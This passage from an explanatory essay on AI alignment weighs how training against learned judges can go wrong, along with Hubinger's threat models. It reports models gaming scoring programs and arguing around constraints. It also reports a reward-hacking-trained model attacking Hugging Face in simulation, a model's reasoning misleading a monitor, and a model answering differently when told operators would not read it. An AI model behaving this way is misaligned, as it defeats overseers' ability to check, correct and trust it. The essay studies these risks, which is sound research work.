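| Training against a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge answers | Medium | High | High |
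| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then amplification with copies of the model | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that only check the model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is safer because it trains the model to match examples rather than impress a judge, but this also limits it to roughly human performance. Amplification is meant to exceed that limit by having the model put questions to copies of itself. Training gives the model an incentive to avoid questions that would make a copy fail, but the model also has detailed information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could cause errors throughout the process. Auditing tools don't train the model, so there is less pressure on it to fool them. Some pressure remains if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes.

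This changes which robustness failures matter most. FAR.AI points out that a main system with good aims might be safe even if others could trick it. A judge that the main system can trick is worse, because the judge's mistakes shape the main system's aims. Someone could therefore accept that chatbot jailbreaks matter little for misuse and still worry a lot about the same weakness in judges.

The main objection is that better judges may make fewer mistakes. FAR.AI takes seriously the possibility that current systems are easy to exploit because they are still incompetent in places, and that truly general ones might be naturally robust. Its evidence against this comes from KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. An opposing program trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo won 97 per cent of its games against it. In 2023 FAR.AI estimated a 20 per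 cent chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45 per cent chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance that they never would. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* adds that different models learn from much the same text and so may share weaknesses, which would make a second judge less helpful than it seems.

People can also correct a judge during training, though FAR.AI doubts that they could always do so faster than the model finds new errors. OpenAI had to do this with GPT-Red. In some exercises, the attacker learned to fool the scoring program without getting the target to really misbehave. For example, one target was told to use no unusual symbols, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, which the scoring program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues added checks that gave invalid attacks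 no reward, and report that these worked very well. The case supports both FAR.AI's prediction and the view that developers can manage the problem, at least while people can still recognise a cheat.

The September assessment also reports that in about 2 to 4 per cent of the training episodes Anthropic checked, a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. Mythos 5 most often did this by reasoning that the tests would not check for the violation. But these rates didn't rise during training, and they should have risen if the judges were steadily rewarding this behaviour.

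Models that do learn to cheat their judges may behave worse elsewhere. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on exercises that encourage reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In a simulation, this version carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, in 38 per cent of runs, while the eight production models tested never did.

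A model can also mislead a judge that it never trained against. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The model's mistaken account misled the monitor as an attacker's false story might, though the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

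### Problems that present models may not reveal

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that success with present models is weak evidence about the hardest problems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he expects that developers can train away any fault they can easily detect, but he worries about faults they can't detect.

The first difficulty is overseeing a system more intelligent than its overseers. Today, people can read what a model did and decide whether it was wrong, even if they need help with a long record. Developers use that judgement to check whether a fix has worked. If a future model does things that nobody can fully understand, they will lose this check.

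The second is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. In early 2024 Hubinger named three ways this could go catastrophically wrong. He put the chance that pretraining alone would produce a misaligned model at 5 to 10 per cent, and has since cut it to between 1 and 5 per cent because larger models have shown no sign of such misalignment. He put the chance that later training would bring out a misaligned character at 10 to 15 per cent. This has happened, but so far such characters have been easy to spot, often because they write down their bad reasoning, which he expects more capable models to hide better.

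Hubinger gave the highest figure, 20 to 25 per cent, to training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such tasks reward gaining money and influence, and enough of this training could produce a system that pursues its own long-term goals. That system would have a reason to behave well during training, because training would then reward its behaviour and leave its goals unchanged. When he wrote this, in late 2025, he thought companies had done too little of this training for the danger to appear.

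If he is right, jailbreaks belong to the easier part of the problem, because a person can usually tell whether a model has given out a dangerous recipe. Closing the gap would show that developers can fix failures they can see. It would be more informative if they kept failing to close it, since that would mean they struggle even with plentiful examples and quick feedback.

An optimist can reply that this argument discounts every success as an easy case, and that developers won't have to solve the hardest version alone if, as Leike expects, AI takes over much of alignment research. The optimist can also cite the 2026 incidents, in which models worked for 10 to 34 hours and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to escape oversight. Biased reasoning had also declined in Anthropic's newest models before the company began to track it closely, so training aimed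 at other things had apparently reduced it.

Hubinger agrees that AI should do as much of this research as possible, but replies that developers would first have to align the AI that does it. The optimist's evidence also depends on researchers being able to tell what a model is concealing. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could harm real systems, it acknowledged the possibility 13 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note that its operators would not read.
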